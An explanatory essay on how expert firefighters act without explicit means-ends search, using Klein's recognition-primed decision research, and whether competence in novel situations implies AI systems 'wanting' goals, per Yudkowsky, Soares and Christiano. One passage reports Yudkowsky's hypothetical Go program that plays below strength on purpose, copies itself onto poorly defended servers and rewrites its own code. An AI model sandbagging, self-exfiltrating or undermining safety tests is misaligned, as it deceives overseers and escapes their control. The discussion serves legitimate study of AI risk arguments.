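# How experts handle unfamiliar situations without explicit means-ends search, and whether they still need goals

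## What means-ends search is and what experts seem to do without

Expert intuition is the ability of experienced people to see what to do without reasoning their way to it. Firefighters, nurses, chess players, pilots and athletes all show it. It interests psychologists and philosophers because it is hard to reconcile with a familiar account of intelligent action, in which a person has a goal in mind, looks for ways to reach it and chooses the best one they find.

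The best-known case that doesn't seem to fit means-ends search comes from fire departments. In 1985 the psychologist Gary Klein and two colleagues asked fireground commanders, the officers who direct crews at a fire, to recall unusual incidents. The researchers expected to hear about hard decisions. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) reported in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* that almost none of the officers described making a decision in the sense of comparing two options and picking one. Yet the officers had given their orders, usually in under a minute. Klein came to think that the first course of action an experienced commander thinks of is generally workable.

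So the commanders seem to have acted competently at unusual fires without listing options or reasoning backward from a goal. They may not have needed a goal. Or they may have done the reasoning years earlier, in training and at other fires, or done it too fast to notice. The fires may also have been less unusual than they looked. To choose among these explanations, we need a fairly exact idea of the means-ends search that the commanders supposedly did without.

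### Means-ends analysis

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence research, gave the familiar picture its exact form when they worked with the programmer Cliff Shaw on a computer program called the General Problem Solver. *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell and Simon, 1958) gave an early account of the program, and their book *Human Problem Solving* (1972) applied the same ideas to people.

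*Problem Solving and Learning* (Anderson, 1993) defines the main terms of their theory. A *state* is a possible situation, or the solver's internal coding of it. An *operator* is an action that turns one state into another. Operators usually have preconditions; for example, a car can shorten a distance only if it runs. The *problem space* is all the states the solver could reach by applying operators. *Search* means finding a sequence of operators that leads from the present state to one that satisfies the goal. The solver can search by acting, or by imagining actions and judging where they would lead. The solver doesn't need to hold the whole space in mind, because they generate paths through it as they search.

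The General Problem Solver uses means-ends analysis, one of many methods for choosing the next operator. Newell and Simon illustrated it with a parent who wants to take his son to nursery school but whose car has a dead battery.

| What he wants | What stands between | What would remove that | What blocks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| His son at nursery school | Distance | Driving there | The car does not work |
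| A car that works | A new battery | Having a repair shop fit one | The shop does not know he needs it |
| A shop that knows | Communication | A telephone | Nothing, so he calls |

Each row follows the same cycle. The parent compares the present state with the wanted one, picks out the most important difference, and looks for an operator known to reduce differences of that type. He applies the operator if he can. If a precondition isn't met, meeting it becomes a subgoal, and the cycle starts again one level down. Once he has made the call, the goals are met in reverse order: the shop fits the battery, the car runs, and he drives his son to school.

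Means-ends analysis differs from simpler methods in its use of subgoals. Under *hill climbing*, a solver always takes whichever step makes the present state look more like the goal. A hill climber with a dead battery might start walking, but would have no reason to call a repair shop, because the call brings the boy no nearer to his school. Means-ends analysis allows useful steps that look irrelevant. It also requires only some knowledge of which actions change which things, not memory of a similar situation, so theorists have tied it to novelty in particular. Anderson holds that it can lead to optimal problem solving in novel situations and believes it is innate in humans and other primates, but he does not think it organizes all human problem solving.

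The goal shapes every step in the example. If the parent had wanted his son at a neighbour's house, a short walk would have been enough and the battery would have been irrelevant. The parent also never compares options, such as the car with the bus or one repair shop with another. He takes the first thing he knows of that changes distance and turns to something else only if it fails. Weighing a full set of alternatives belongs to a different theory, the classical theory of rational choice, and a person who never does it may still be a model means-ends reasoner.

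According to Anderson, Newell held that routine activity and real problem solving have the same underlying organization and differ in how much search they involve. With practice, a person learns which operator applies and no longer has to search for it, but the search resumes when something odd turns up during a routine. Experts would then be the limiting case of Newell's theory, where no search remains. This view is reasonable, but if behaviour without any search still counts as movement through a problem space, a commander's report of having simply known what to do cannot be evidence against the theory. Testing it requires other evidence, such as what experts do when the routine breaks down.

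Newell and Simon's approach dominated the study of problem solving for more than three decades. According to Ohlsson's *The Problems with Problem Solving* (2012), it stopped driving research on complex thought in the early 1990s. The work on firefighters was becoming more widely known at roughly the same time.

### Three claims that are often run together

"Experts don't reason from goals" can mean at least three things:

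- No comparison: the expert does not weigh one option against another.
- No search: the expert does not try out actions, in the world or in imagination, to find one that leads where it should.
- No represented end: the expert holds no outcome in mind or brain as a target, so that a change in the wanted outcome alone would leave the behaviour as it was.

People can search without comparing options. The parent with the dead battery does, and so did the staff in a forest-fire incident that Klein describes in *Decision Making in Action* (Klein, Orasanu and colleagues, 1993). The staff were planning to move crews to and from the fire line along a key road when one of them pointed out that a slight shift in the wind could quickly bring the fire across it. The others saw the danger, closed the road and switched to a less convenient one. No one compared the merits of the two roads. But they imagined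 a course of action, saw that it could end badly and replaced it, which is search by Newell and Simon's definition, carried out one path at a time.

People can also have a goal without searching for a way to reach it. Suppose the battery is fixed and the parent has driven to the nursery every weekday for a year. He doesn't plan the trip or think ahead beyond the traffic. If he hears as he leaves that his son is spending the day with a grandmother instead, and he knows the way to her house equally well, he takes that road, again without planning. His behaviour changes only because the outcome he wants has changed. Klein's model of recognition-primed decisions, which grew out of the fireground interviews, also allows for goals without search. In the model, a commander who recognizes a type of situation knows at the same moment which goals are plausible, which cues to watch, what to expect next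 and what the usual response is.

The last claim would be true of the same parent on a Saturday when he sets out for the shops and finds himself outside the nursery. He has a habit of turning at the junction because the turn once served a purpose, but that purpose isn't guiding him now. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who studied operators of industrial plant, thought that a good deal of competent work is closer to this than people suppose. *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983) distinguishes activity that is oriented towards a goal from activity that the goal controls. In familiar surroundings, behaviour is controlled by stored rules that have survived because they worked before, and the goal is often "found implicitly in the situation releasing the stored rules". However, the brain may still represent a goal that nobody has formulated. An observer can't tell whether it does by watching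 the parent on an ordinary weekday, and would need to see a day when the habit no longer serves the goal, such as that Saturday.

The commanders' testimony is direct evidence about whether they compared options. It is weaker evidence about search, since a person may look ahead without being able to report it. If anything, it counts against the claim that experts do without ends, because Klein and colleagues write that the commanders felt their actions followed from their knowledge, what they perceived and their goals at that moment.

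Different research traditions make different claims. Naturalistic decision making, a field Klein helped to found, studies experienced people working under changing conditions with ill-defined goals. Its researchers mainly dispute the idea that a decision is a choice among options. Researchers on ecological rationality, of whom the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer is the best known, argue that simple rules can work without much search when they fit the environment. Researchers who study habit and reinforcement learning distinguish actions chosen for a foreseen outcome from actions chosen on a cached value, a stored estimate of how good an action is that includes no record of the outcome behind it. Chess researchers have long asked how much of a master's strength comes from recognition and how much from look-ahead. Phenomenologists such as Hubert Dreyfus make the strongest claim, that skilled action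 needs no mental representation of its goal.

### Three grades of unfamiliarity

"Novel", like "goal", can mean several things. Every fire is new in a weak sense, because no two are alike. The important difference is how a situation relates to what the person already has in memory, and it helps to separate three grades of novelty on that basis.

A fire in a house that the crew has never entered is a *new instance of a known kind*. The layout may be unfamiliar, but an officer with twenty years' service has attended so many house fires that they have merged into a general pattern, and recognizing that pattern brings the response to mind.

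A *new combination of known parts* requires more of an expert. One of Klein's commanders faced a fire at a chemical plant, with a burning structure, flowing chemicals and nearby storage tanks that might explode. Foam smothers a chemical fire and water cools a tank, but using both at once dilutes the foam and makes it useless. The commander cooled the tanks with water, judged from the steam and heat waves coming off them when they were safe, and only then switched to foam. An experienced officer could know each of these facts in advance, but the commander had to fit the order and timing to that site.

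The most unfamiliar situations are those that *no stored pattern fits*. The nearest case in the fireground interviews is a blaze at an oil pumping station that took a week to contain. It was beyond anything the local crews had experienced, and the man in charge eventually brought in consultants. Rasmussen writes that when people have no rule from earlier encounters, they make the goal explicit and test plans against it, by trial and error or in thought. On this view, goals and search are not apparent in familiar work but reappear when the work becomes unfamiliar. The switch can be slow, however. Rasmussen quotes an operator from the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident who told Congress that the crew had still been trying to work out "which procedure to go by", although nobody had written a procedure for what was happening.

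*Human capability to cope with unexpected events* (2017), a review published by the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority, describes a similar scheme by the sociologist Ron Westrum. Regular threats occur often enough for an organization to prepare a standard response, irregular threats such as the Apollo 13 accident call for improvisation, and unexampled events such as the attacks of 11 September 2001 force people to change the framework in which they think. These categories match the three grades only roughly, because Westrum sorts threats by what they demand of an organization, whereas the grades depend on one person's memory. An event can also be surprising without being unfamiliar, as when an anaesthetist is taken aback by a familiar complication that comes at a bad time.

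The grade depends on memory, so the same situation can fall at opposite ends for two people. At the start of the volume by Klein and colleagues, Judith Orasanu and Terry Connolly describe a banker who suffers attacks of agonizing pain in the face. An emergency physician suspects stress, a dentist replaces two fillings, an endodontist performs a root canal, and the attacks get worse. A neurologist then recognizes a classic case of trigeminal neuralgia, a nerve disorder, within five minutes. To the neurologist, the banker was a new instance of a known kind. The others had no pattern that fitted, or had the wrong one. An outsider who called the case "unusual" would have learned very little about what the neurologist did.

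An incident can also be unfamiliar as a whole even though most of its parts are familiar. A commander may never have seen a similar fire and still know at once that the crowd has to move back. A study that selects rare incidents and then counts the decisions within them may therefore collect mostly familiar decisions. There is also little evidence from the most unfamiliar situations. In *Adaptive Skill as The Conditio Sine Qua Non of Expertise*, Ward, Gore and colleagues gathered 140 publications that deal explicitly with expertise and adaptation, and found little empirical data on adaptive skill.

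### Why the question matters to arguments about AI

Some writers on the risks of advanced AI hold that competence in novel situations brings goals with it. Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the term "consequentialist cognition", which an entry of that name in the online reference work Arbital explains as selecting means by their predicted ends, together with a preference over ends. Nate Soares (2023), in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, argues that a system able to carry out long tasks in a surprising world will keep steering back towards some target despite obstacles, which he calls "wanting" in the behaviourist sense. If that is right, nobody could build a machine that copes with the unforeseen but has no aims to worry about. An experienced fire commander who gets people out by the front stairs when the side stairs are burning already "wants" in Soares's sense, whatever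 is going on in his head. He could be a counterexample only to the stronger thesis that a competent agent must represent the outcome internally, and only if he manages without such a representation at fires that fit no stored pattern.

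## The case that competence in novel situations requires represented ends

In 1890, the American psychologist and philosopher William James distinguished minds from mere mechanisms by comparing Romeo with iron filings. Filings fly straight to a magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card and never pass round its edges. Romeo goes just as straight to Juliet when nothing is in the way, but if a wall separates them, he climbs it or finds another way. The filings follow a fixed path, so whether they reach the magnet is an accident, while Romeo can vary his path indefinitely to reach a fixed end. James took the pursuit of future ends, with a choice of means, as the mark of mentality.

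James also thought that in an intelligent agent, the idea of the end helps determine what the agent does before the end exists. An observer who applies the test sees only the agent's behavior, and James knew of a case where behavior might pass the test without such an idea guiding it. If an experimenter puts acid on the right knee of a headless frog, the right foot wipes it off. If the experimenter then amputates that foot, the frog will often use the left one. Some physiologists concluded that the spinal cord acts for a purpose, but James remarked on how machine-like a headless frog's movements were.

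James did think that the more complex an animal's surroundings are, the less it can leave to the parts of its nervous system that respond only to what is present. A person steps aside from a rattlesnake because they imagine the strike, the pain and the swelling, none of which has happened. An animal that snaps at food whenever it appears can't weigh the bait against the trap. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar argument about machines.

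### Predicting, ranking and searching

In Yudkowsky's account of consequentialist cognition, as described on Arbital, an agent like Romeo predicts what would follow from the actions open to it, ranks those outcomes, searches for an action that leads to a highly ranked one, and takes that action. The parent with the dead battery fits this description, with a ranking of only two levels: his son is at nursery or he isn't. He searches by working backward from his goal, but a chess program that searches forward through moves and replies fits equally well.

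An agent that is unsure where its actions will lead needs more than a ranking. Suppose a fire commander can send a crew into a burning building, with a 90% chance of saving it and a 10% chance that someone is badly hurt. He can also fight the fire from outside, which will lose the building but hurt nobody. He ranks a saved building above a lost one, and a lost one above an injury. That doesn't settle the matter, because a ranking leaves out how much worse the injury is. He needs a number U(*o*) for the value of each outcome *o*, and he then picks the action *a* with the highest expected value:

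EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

Here P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of outcome *o* if he takes action *a*, and the sum runs over all outcomes. If he values a saved building at 100, a lost one at 60 and an injury at −500, sending the crew in scores 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40. Staying outside scores 60, so he keeps the crew out. Real commanders don't do this sum at a fire. Yudkowsky claims only that something in a competent agent does a job of this kind.

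Some systems only appear to choose actions by predicting their consequences, and Yudkowsky calls them pseudoconsequentialist. A program that has learned to play the video game Pong may have no model of what happens when it moves the paddle, and may just repeat what won last time. A rat in a familiar maze may repeat the turns that used to lead to food. Spiders weave webs that catch prey because natural selection, which has no model of anything, favoured the genes of spiders whose webs did so. Results like these depend on surroundings that stay much the same. Natural selection didn't adjust at once when people began to use birth control, and human DNA is still the product of selection for a world without it.

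A stored policy and a real search can produce the same behaviour in familiar surroundings. They should produce different behaviour when the surroundings change, which is the main reason to think that novel situations in particular require represented ends.

In a chatroom conversation they later published, Yudkowsky answered questions from Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger. Yudkowsky said that a blender can be very good at blending apples without having that as a goal. He would think differently of a blender that spat out oranges, pushed itself off the kitchen counter, stuck wires into a socket to burn its way through to the apples, and blended them. It would have to do this more than once, in different houses or from different starting positions. He would be impressed that it kept reaching the same result, which would be very unlikely if nothing were steering it.

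Yudkowsky was less impressed by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. AlphaGo looks ahead through possible moves using Monte Carlo tree search, and he thinks this makes programs of its type more consequentialist than humans are most of the time. But he called AlphaGo "relatively narrowly consequentialist", because it searches only over what happens on a Go board. A more consequentialist Go program might, without being trained to, play below its strength so that people who thought they could win would play it more often. It might also exploit a network flaw to copy itself onto poorly defended servers and play there, or rewrite parts of its own code and check whether the new version won more often.

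Consequentialism in this sense can vary in how much of an agent's behaviour comes from search and in how wide a range of outcomes the search covers. AlphaGo searches a lot over a tiny range of outcomes, while people search less over a much wider one. Arbital illustrates this wider range with a chess move that wins a game that wins a tournament, with prize money that pays for a rented car to fetch milk from the supermarket. If people search less than AlphaGo most of the time, a commander who handles an ordinary house fire without any search is consistent with Yudkowsky's account. Only a commander who also did without search when his stored responses no longer fit would be a problem for it.

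### Why a surprising world seems to call for a target

Soares's argument is about tasks rather than minds. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, he began from two observations about the AI systems of 2023. They were poor at long tasks, such as large and novel engineering projects, and they showed little behaviour that looked like wanting. He claimed that these were more or less the same fact. Together with an earlier comment of his that a reader quoted in the discussion of the post, his reasoning runs roughly as follows:

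1. To succeed at a long task in the real world is to bring about a particular outcome that is hard to reach.
2. The world is too large, too hidden and too surprising for anyone to work out a complete plan in advance.
3. An agent that succeeds must therefore work out much of what to do along the way, after each surprise.
4. If each surprise sent the agent off towards a different target, it would not reliably reach the one it started with.
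5. So an agent that reliably succeeds keeps turning back towards the same target, whatever gets in its way.
6. To do that is to want the outcome in the behaviourist sense.

Soares supported the second premise with the example of a biologist who has to run twenty experiments, each with three possible results, and wants to plan in advance what to do in every case. The plan must cover 3²⁰ sequences of results, or about 3.5 billion. If she decides as the results come in, she has to respond to only twenty. The complete plan would also have to contain everything she would learn from results that never occur, including any that would make her rethink the subject. Soares therefore describes a reasoner as a way of compressing a plan. Even chess has too many possible games for a program to specify all its moves at the start.

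This is convincing as an argument against complete plans, but the third premise doesn't quite follow from it. An agent can respond to each surprise without working anything out if it has a store of responses that depend on the present situation. A fire commander, for example, only needs a response to the fire as it now is, and thousands of possible histories may lead to fires that call for the same response. He could therefore have far fewer situations to recognize than plans he would otherwise have to write. The argument needs surprises that no stored response fits, and Soares doesn't show how common those are.

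The last two steps have the opposite weakness of being hard to deny. Soares himself says the point seems "almost tautological", since by his definition anyone who reliably reaches an outcome despite obstacles has shown that they want it. He adds that wanting comes in degrees and that an agent may pursue something other than what training or evolution selected it for. Humans pursue good meals and the admiration of friends, which once led to having many descendants. Their invention of birth control shows that they don't pursue descendants as such.

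Yudkowsky and Soares restated the argument more fully in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and its online supplement. One page of the supplement, *The Road to Wanting*, describes the steps between a rock and a planner. A rock rolling downhill stops in the first ravine. A thermostat keeps a house between two temperatures in varied weather, but it makes no predictions, and if its thermometer sticks at 67°F it will run the heater forever. The digger wasp *Sphex* leaves a dead cricket at the entrance to her burrow while she checks inside. When the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away during the check, the wasp dragged it back and checked again, up to forty times. In another colony of the same species, a wasp took the cricket straight in after two or three repetitions. Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that a beaver can treat a leak as something to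 stop by whatever means work, and can look for better twigs if the first ones break.

Yudkowsky and Soares then compare two drivers. One has memorized a series of turns, such as a sharp left at the gas station, and the other has learned the street map. Both can make the usual trip, but the driver who knows the map can also plan routes for trips they have never made. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that memorized policies generalize much more slowly than a model of the world combined with a search for plans and a way of evaluating outcomes. They think the change from one to the other is gradual and that even a little planning is useful. They argue that if extra flexibility had brought no benefit below the human level, mice would have kept brains the size of a spider's.

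The comparison of the drivers is the best argument in the supplement for represented ends, because it explains why an agent with a goal and a map should do better in new places. The argument from brain size is weaker because it shows only that larger brains brought a net benefit. That benefit could also have come from storing more patterns and telling them apart more finely, as some psychologists think an expert's memory does. The driver comparison also leaves out drivers like the parent who takes a familiar road to the grandmother's house without planning. They can handle a new choice among known destinations but get stuck when the road is closed.

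Yudkowsky and Soares also consider how hard a task has to be before it calls for this sort of persistence. In *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, another page of the supplement, they ask whether an AI could cure Alzheimer's disease without making plans and persisting through setbacks. "Possibly", they answer, since the cure might turn out to be a simple drug. They think cancer is more likely to need a driven system, and ageing more likely still. Their argument therefore allows that systems that want very little could do a good deal of impressive work, so only a very demanding task would test it.

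### Mechanism and behaviour

The word "wanting" covers two claims in these writings. The *behaviour claim* is that an agent competent in novel situations reaches the same outcome from many starting points and past many obstacles. The *mechanism claim* is that it does so because something inside it predicts outcomes, evaluates them and searches for actions that lead to good ones. Soares officially makes only the behaviour claim and disclaims any view about an AI's internal states. The supplement, *Resources for Chapter 3*, likewise defines an AI that wants something as one that will "behave as though it wants things". But Soares also finds it hard to imagine a successful long-term planner that doesn't "contain some reasonably strong optimization", and when Yudkowsky and Soares describe a plan-searching engine with an outcome evaluator, they are talking about mechanism.

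Flexible behaviour does not guarantee that there is a search over outcomes, nor does such a search guarantee success. A headless frog that wipes off acid with its remaining foot behaves a little like Romeo, but few people would say its spinal cord searches over outcomes. A person can predict, rank and search with great care and still fail because their model of the world is wrong. The wasps illustrate how little behaviour reveals about mechanism. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that the flexible colony may have had only a slightly better set of fixed rules, including one for skipping a step when things go wrong.

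The mechanism claim also combines search with a represented end, but even a thermostat can have the second without the first. Turning the dial from 70°F to 65°F changes the target, and the house ends up cooler, though the thermostat doesn't compare alternative actions or predict their results.

Expert intuition does little to undermine the behaviour claim. Researchers choose to study commanders, nurses and chess masters because they get good results in varied conditions, so these experts have largely passed the test before anyone interviews them. If a commander says that he made no decision and simply knew what to do, we can't tell from this whether he would have got people out by another route. Refuting the behaviour claim would require finding an expert who succeeds reliably in novel situations but doesn't reliably bring about any particular outcome, and it is hard to see what "succeeds"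 would then mean.

The same commander's report bears on the mechanism claim. If he didn't look ahead and no represented end guided him, then at least one competent agent lacks the mechanism Yudkowsky describes. How much this matters depends partly on whether past search can substitute for present search, which the alignment researchers Jeremy Gillen and Matt MacDermott have debated.

Yudkowsky's view implies that a commander who says he just knew what to do is unaware of the consequentialist structure behind his choice. In Ngo and Yudkowsky, a published discussion, the AI researcher Richard Ngo observed that people often don't see their own concepts as means to a destination. His example was an instinct against killing, which evolution shaped but which doesn't feel like a way of getting anything. Yudkowsky replied that this was "a defect of human reflectivity about their consequentialist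 structure", not a departure from that structure. He complained that others recognize consequentialism only when people think about consequences explicitly and in words.

That reply is partly right, since people may look ahead without being able to report it. But if testimony can't count against the mechanism claim, Yudkowsky can't use it as support either, and he needs other evidence that experts search. Ngo argued that if evolution built human consequentialism for one environment, people will carry it over to a new one only if they can reflect on it or if the two environments are very similar. Yudkowsky disagreed, saying that the pattern behind the behaviour is simple and that simple patterns carry over even where the resemblance is weak. Their disagreement can partly be tested, because an expert's skill should survive a change of conditions better if it rests on a simple general pattern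 than if it rests on many particular ones. Psychologists can also look for represented ends without relying on testimony, for example by making an outcome worthless and watching whether people still act to get it.

### Knowing what would achieve something without wanting it

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected to Soares's argument in the comments on the post. Suppose a system gives good answers when people ask it how to get as much X as possible. It might want X, or it might only be good at working out which actions lead to which consequences. People can find out by asking it the same question about Y. If it still steers towards X, it has a want that matters to arguments about AI risk. If it answers the question about Y just as well, it has a skill that anyone can use for any goal.

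One commenter in the thread replied that a system can't just hand over an answer when the task is complicated enough, and quoted Soares's point about complete plans. Soares had written that, for a really difficult task, a question-answering system would have to report that it had failed, return a plan that involved running another reasoner in real time, or receive observations as they came in and give out one step at a time. In the last two cases, where the task gets done, a reasoner is steering events as they unfold, and calling the system an "oracle" doesn't make it less of an agent.

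Another commenter saw no great difference between asking once and asking again whenever something happens. The commenter's example was a six-month project in which a person rates how promising each hour of an AI's work seems. The whole arrangement could keep returning to a distant target, even though the AI was trained only to do an hour's work that a reviewer would approve of. Premises 1 to 5 would then hold for the arrangement but might not hold for the AI. The commenter acknowledged that it is uncertain whether such a system could match one that cares about the final result.

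Christiano's more general complaint was that "want" changes meaning during the argument. Language-model agents already propose ways around obstacles when someone asks them to achieve X, so in Soares's sense they already want X. But the person who wrote the prompt can make them want Y by changing it, whereas the arguments about risk depend on wants that people can neither control nor test for. Christiano thought the conclusion rested on a sleight of hand if the argument used the weaker sense to claim that long tasks require wanting and the stronger sense to claim that an AI will undermine its safety tests. He did expect more powerful systems to be more likely to want things, but he attributed this to training that rewards them across many different contexts and saw no special connection with long tasks.

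A defender of the post answered that a want which people can see and change is still a want. Soares's title mentions only wanting, not wanting that is hidden or beyond control. On this view, it makes sense to establish first that competence at long tasks comes with wants, and then to ask whether people will be able to read and redirect them. Christiano replied that the post then offered little beyond the observation that language-model agents pursue goals and are getting better at it. By the end, the defender wondered whether they disagreed at all. A later reviewer similarly called the post correct but obvious, and complained that it wasn't clear about what it was arguing for. The reviewer also pointed out that an agent can want both to finish a long task and to act with integrity, and that the second want can win when they conflict.

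The defender's answer successfully defends what Soares wrote, and Christiano is right about what it leaves unproved. His objection doesn't count against represented ends, however. A system that works towards X when asked for X, and towards Y when asked for Y, changes its behaviour because its target has changed, so it clearly meets the definition of having a represented end. Christiano denies only that having an end during a task implies having a lasting end of one's own. Experts at work often seem to be in the position he describes. A fire commander whose chief radios him to let the warehouse burn and keep the road open can turn all his skill to keeping it open, whatever he privately thinks of the warehouse.

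## Klein's model of recognition-primed decisions

When Klein and his two colleagues began interviewing fire commanders in 1985, they expected that a commander who had to act within seconds would compare only two options, because he wouldn't have time to list them all. They thought this hypothesis was radical. The first fire chief Klein spoke to warned him that the interview would be short, because he didn't make decisions. He said he only followed procedure, but when Klein asked to see it, the chief admitted that it wasn't written down. The story appears in *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)*, by ShadowBox Training, a company whose courses draw on Klein's work. Klein and his colleagues eventually decided that their hypothesis had been too cautious, because most of the time the commanders had considered only one option.

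### The fireground study

Klein and colleagues interviewed 26 officers, who averaged 23 years' experience and all had at least 12. The officers described 32 incidents, nearly all of them fires, that had tested them as commanders or had been unusual. Each interview took about two hours. The officer first told the whole story, and the interviewers then went back over it with a timeline. For each decision, they asked what he had known, what he had wanted to achieve, what else he had considered, and where a less experienced officer might have gone wrong.

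The researchers counted decision points rather than incidents. A decision point was a moment at which the officer could have done something else, even if he hadn't thought of it at the time, and usually he hadn't. The interviewers then asked what a novice might have foolishly tried, and sometimes they had to suggest an alternative themselves. At one house fire, an officer sent a crew inside with a hose. The crew could instead have taken the hose round the back, broken some windows and attacked the fire from there, which might even have been faster. The officer had never considered this. But he could explain that water from the back would have driven the fire further into the house, and he could say when it would have been the right choice, for instance if the house had been empty or not worth saving. The researchers could therefore count a decision point, even though he had not felt that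 he was deciding anything.

They found 156 decision points and sorted them by how the officer had arrived at his action.

| How the officer arrived at the action | Decision points | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the situation to a prototype or a remembered case | 127 | 81% |
| Deliberated between options | 18 | 12% |
| Constructed an option for an unfamiliar situation | 11 | 7% |
| Chose from options that someone else supplied | 0 | 0% |

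A prototype is the general pattern left by many similar incidents. Only three of the 127 matches involved a particular past case, although the researchers had expected the commanders to reason by analogy with particular fires. In one, an officer saw a billboard near the roof of a burning apartment building, remembered another that had fallen off a roof, and ordered the crowd back. The 127 also include three moments when an officer changed his plan because something did not fit the pattern. One of these officers ordered his crew out of a house just before the floor collapsed into a basement fire.

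Even the officers who deliberated did little of it. One had to get a firefighter into an attic after the stairs had burned. He chose a hand ladder over what was left of the staircase because the ladder was safer. Another, who feared that a gas leak would start fires in nearby houses, came to one that was empty. He considered breaking in or looking for a key, and decided against breaking in because he didn't want the public to think of firefighters as "ax-wielding morons". In cases like these, the officer decided on the basis of one or a few considerations, and nobody scored the options on every dimension that mattered. Eight of the 18 deliberated decisions came from the oil pumping station fire. ShadowBox Training leaves that fire out, which is why it reports 117 matches in 134 decision points.

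The officers estimated that 78% of the decisions took less than a minute. The estimates include the time they took to choose an action but not the time they spent sizing up the situation, which Klein and colleagues came to see as often the most important part of the decision.

### From recognition to action

The recognition-primed decision model starts with what the commander perceives. At a fire in a plastics factory, an officer saw smoke coming from the front of the building and took it for a simple fire. That judgment gave him a goal (putting the fire out at its seat) and a usual action (training his hoses on the source of the smoke). It also gave him a cue to watch, the color of the smoke, and an expectation that it would turn whitish within 30 to 60 seconds if the water was reaching the seat of the fire.

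Recognition brings one action to mind, the most typical for that kind of situation. If there is no time to think, the commander carries it out. Otherwise, he may first run a mental simulation, imagining the action at this fire, with this crew, and looking for what might go wrong. If he finds no problem, he goes ahead. If he finds one, he tries to modify the action, and if he can't fix it, he rejects it and turns to the next most typical one. He always has some action ready, whereas someone scoring a list of options has none until the scoring is finished.

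A commander who works this way is satisficing, Herbert Simon's term for taking the first option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. Simon had not explained how people can reliably find such an option without generating many. Klein's answer is that experience leads people to think of a workable option first, and *Recognition-Primed Decision Model*, a page on his website, calls this the model's "most critical assertion". The psychologist Amos Tversky had described another way to save effort, called elimination by aspects, in which a person starts with several options and rules out those that fail on one criterion, then those that fail on the next, until one is left. Klein and colleagues thought this could still take too long at a fire, and they pointed out that the remaining option might fail on a criterion the person had not reached.

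Klein later divided the model into three variants, which he described in *Naturalistic Decision Making and Wildland Firefighting* (Klein, 1995). The simplest is a plain match. The officer who sent his hose crew into the house, for example, knew what kind of fire it was and what to do about it.

In another variant, the commander has to diagnose the situation because it is unfamiliar or because something he expected doesn't happen. At the plastics factory, the smoke did not turn white, so the officer tried out explanations of what he saw rather than actions. He first concluded that the fire was burning further inside and sent men onto the roof to let out the heat. They reported that part of it felt spongy. Any roof can feel spongy to someone inexperienced, so he went up to check, and then ordered everyone off. He now believed that the fire was larger than he had thought and was probably right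 under them.

This kind of diagnosis can go badly wrong. In an example from Klein and colleagues, an Israeli general had to decide in 1973 what to do about a Libyan airliner that had strayed off course. The plane seemed to prepare to land and then fled west. The general could not imagine an honest pilot doing this, so he concluded that the flight was not legitimate and that he had to stop it from escaping. It was a lost passenger flight, and most of the people on board died. Klein thinks it is hard to name a better strategy even in hindsight. But the general treated his failure to imagine an innocent explanation as evidence that there was none, and that inference is reliable only if he could have thought of the plausible innocent explanations.

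In the remaining variant, the expert also evaluates an action before taking it. An acting lieutenant in charge of a rescue squad came to a crashed car with an unconscious driver and doors that would not open. Other firefighters shouted for the standard tool, the jaws of life, which pries metal apart hydraulically. The lieutenant saw that the posts holding up the roof were almost completely severed, and he had heard of crews lifting people out through the top of a car. He spent a few seconds imagining how he would move the driver, at what angle, and how he would support his back. The plan seemed to work. He imagined it at least once more and gave the order. He seems not to have foreseen that the driver's legs were wedged under the dashboard, and other firefighters had to free them before he could finish the lift.

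Klein and colleagues use this rescue to illustrate evaluation without comparison, and the lieutenant did judge his plan by imagining it, without weighing it against the other method. Still, his colleagues were shouting the other method at him. He hesitated over the standard method, thought of another, and adopted it once he was satisfied that it would work, which is quite close to choosing between two options.

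### The overpass rescue

The rescue that best shows the model at work took place on a winter evening in 1985. A lieutenant's rescue squad answered a call about a woman threatening to jump from a highway overpass. They found her semi-conscious, lying face down across the narrow metal bars that held up a road sign above an interstate. Two of the lieutenant's men climbed out without safety ropes and took hold of her arms and legs. He had to find a way to secure her before she slipped.

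He first thought of the Kingsley harness, the standard equipment, which snaps on quickly from the front. But the woman was face down, and when he imagined his men moving her into position, he saw that this would endanger both her and them. He then considered attaching the harness from behind, but thought it would severely strain her back. (Tests the next day showed that he was right.) He rejected the harness and thought of the Howd strap, another standard piece of equipment, which loops onto a victim. It also attaches from the front, so he rejected it too.

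Next he tried to think of another way to use the strap, but found none simple enough to talk his crew through. Finally, he remembered the ladder belt, which firefighters wear around the waist and clip to a ladder so they won't fall. It could go on from behind, it had only one buckle, and a rope could tie it to the crew above. He ordered it brought out. Less than a minute had passed since he reached the overpass.

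The ladder belt did not work. With it in place, the lieutenant tried to have his men rig a Howd strap around the woman's upper body to raise her, but they could not follow his directions. She began to roll off the bar. A second crew had raised a ladder from the highway below and said they were ready to catch her, so the lieutenant had his men guide her down with the belt. Ladder belts are sized for firefighters in heavy protective coats, and she was slender and completely limp, so she slid through it and fell into the arms of the crew on the ladder. The lieutenant realized only later that he could have tied the rope to her wrists. Firefighters no longer thought of rope as a main rescue tool, and he had not considered it.

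Recognition explains why the lieutenant thought of the harness and the strap first. Klein and colleagues suggest that a prototype may come with a queue of responses, here the usual one and a backup. But he also tested both in imagination, which already counts as search. The forest-fire staff searched in the same way when they gave up the key road. Part of the lieutenant's search even looks like means-ends analysis. The harness had a precondition, that the victim face the right way, and he considered moving her to meet it before he gave up on the harness.

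After he had rejected the harness and the strap, the two standard devices, there was no usual response left to recognize. Rejecting them had shown him that he needed something that fastened from behind, that would not require moving her, and that he could explain to men balancing on metal bars. He knew ladder belts from experience but had never used one in that type of situation, and he thought of it by looking for something that would serve his purpose. Throughout, he kept to the same end and varied the means, like James's Romeo at the wall. He was still searching, even though he never compared the four options with one another.

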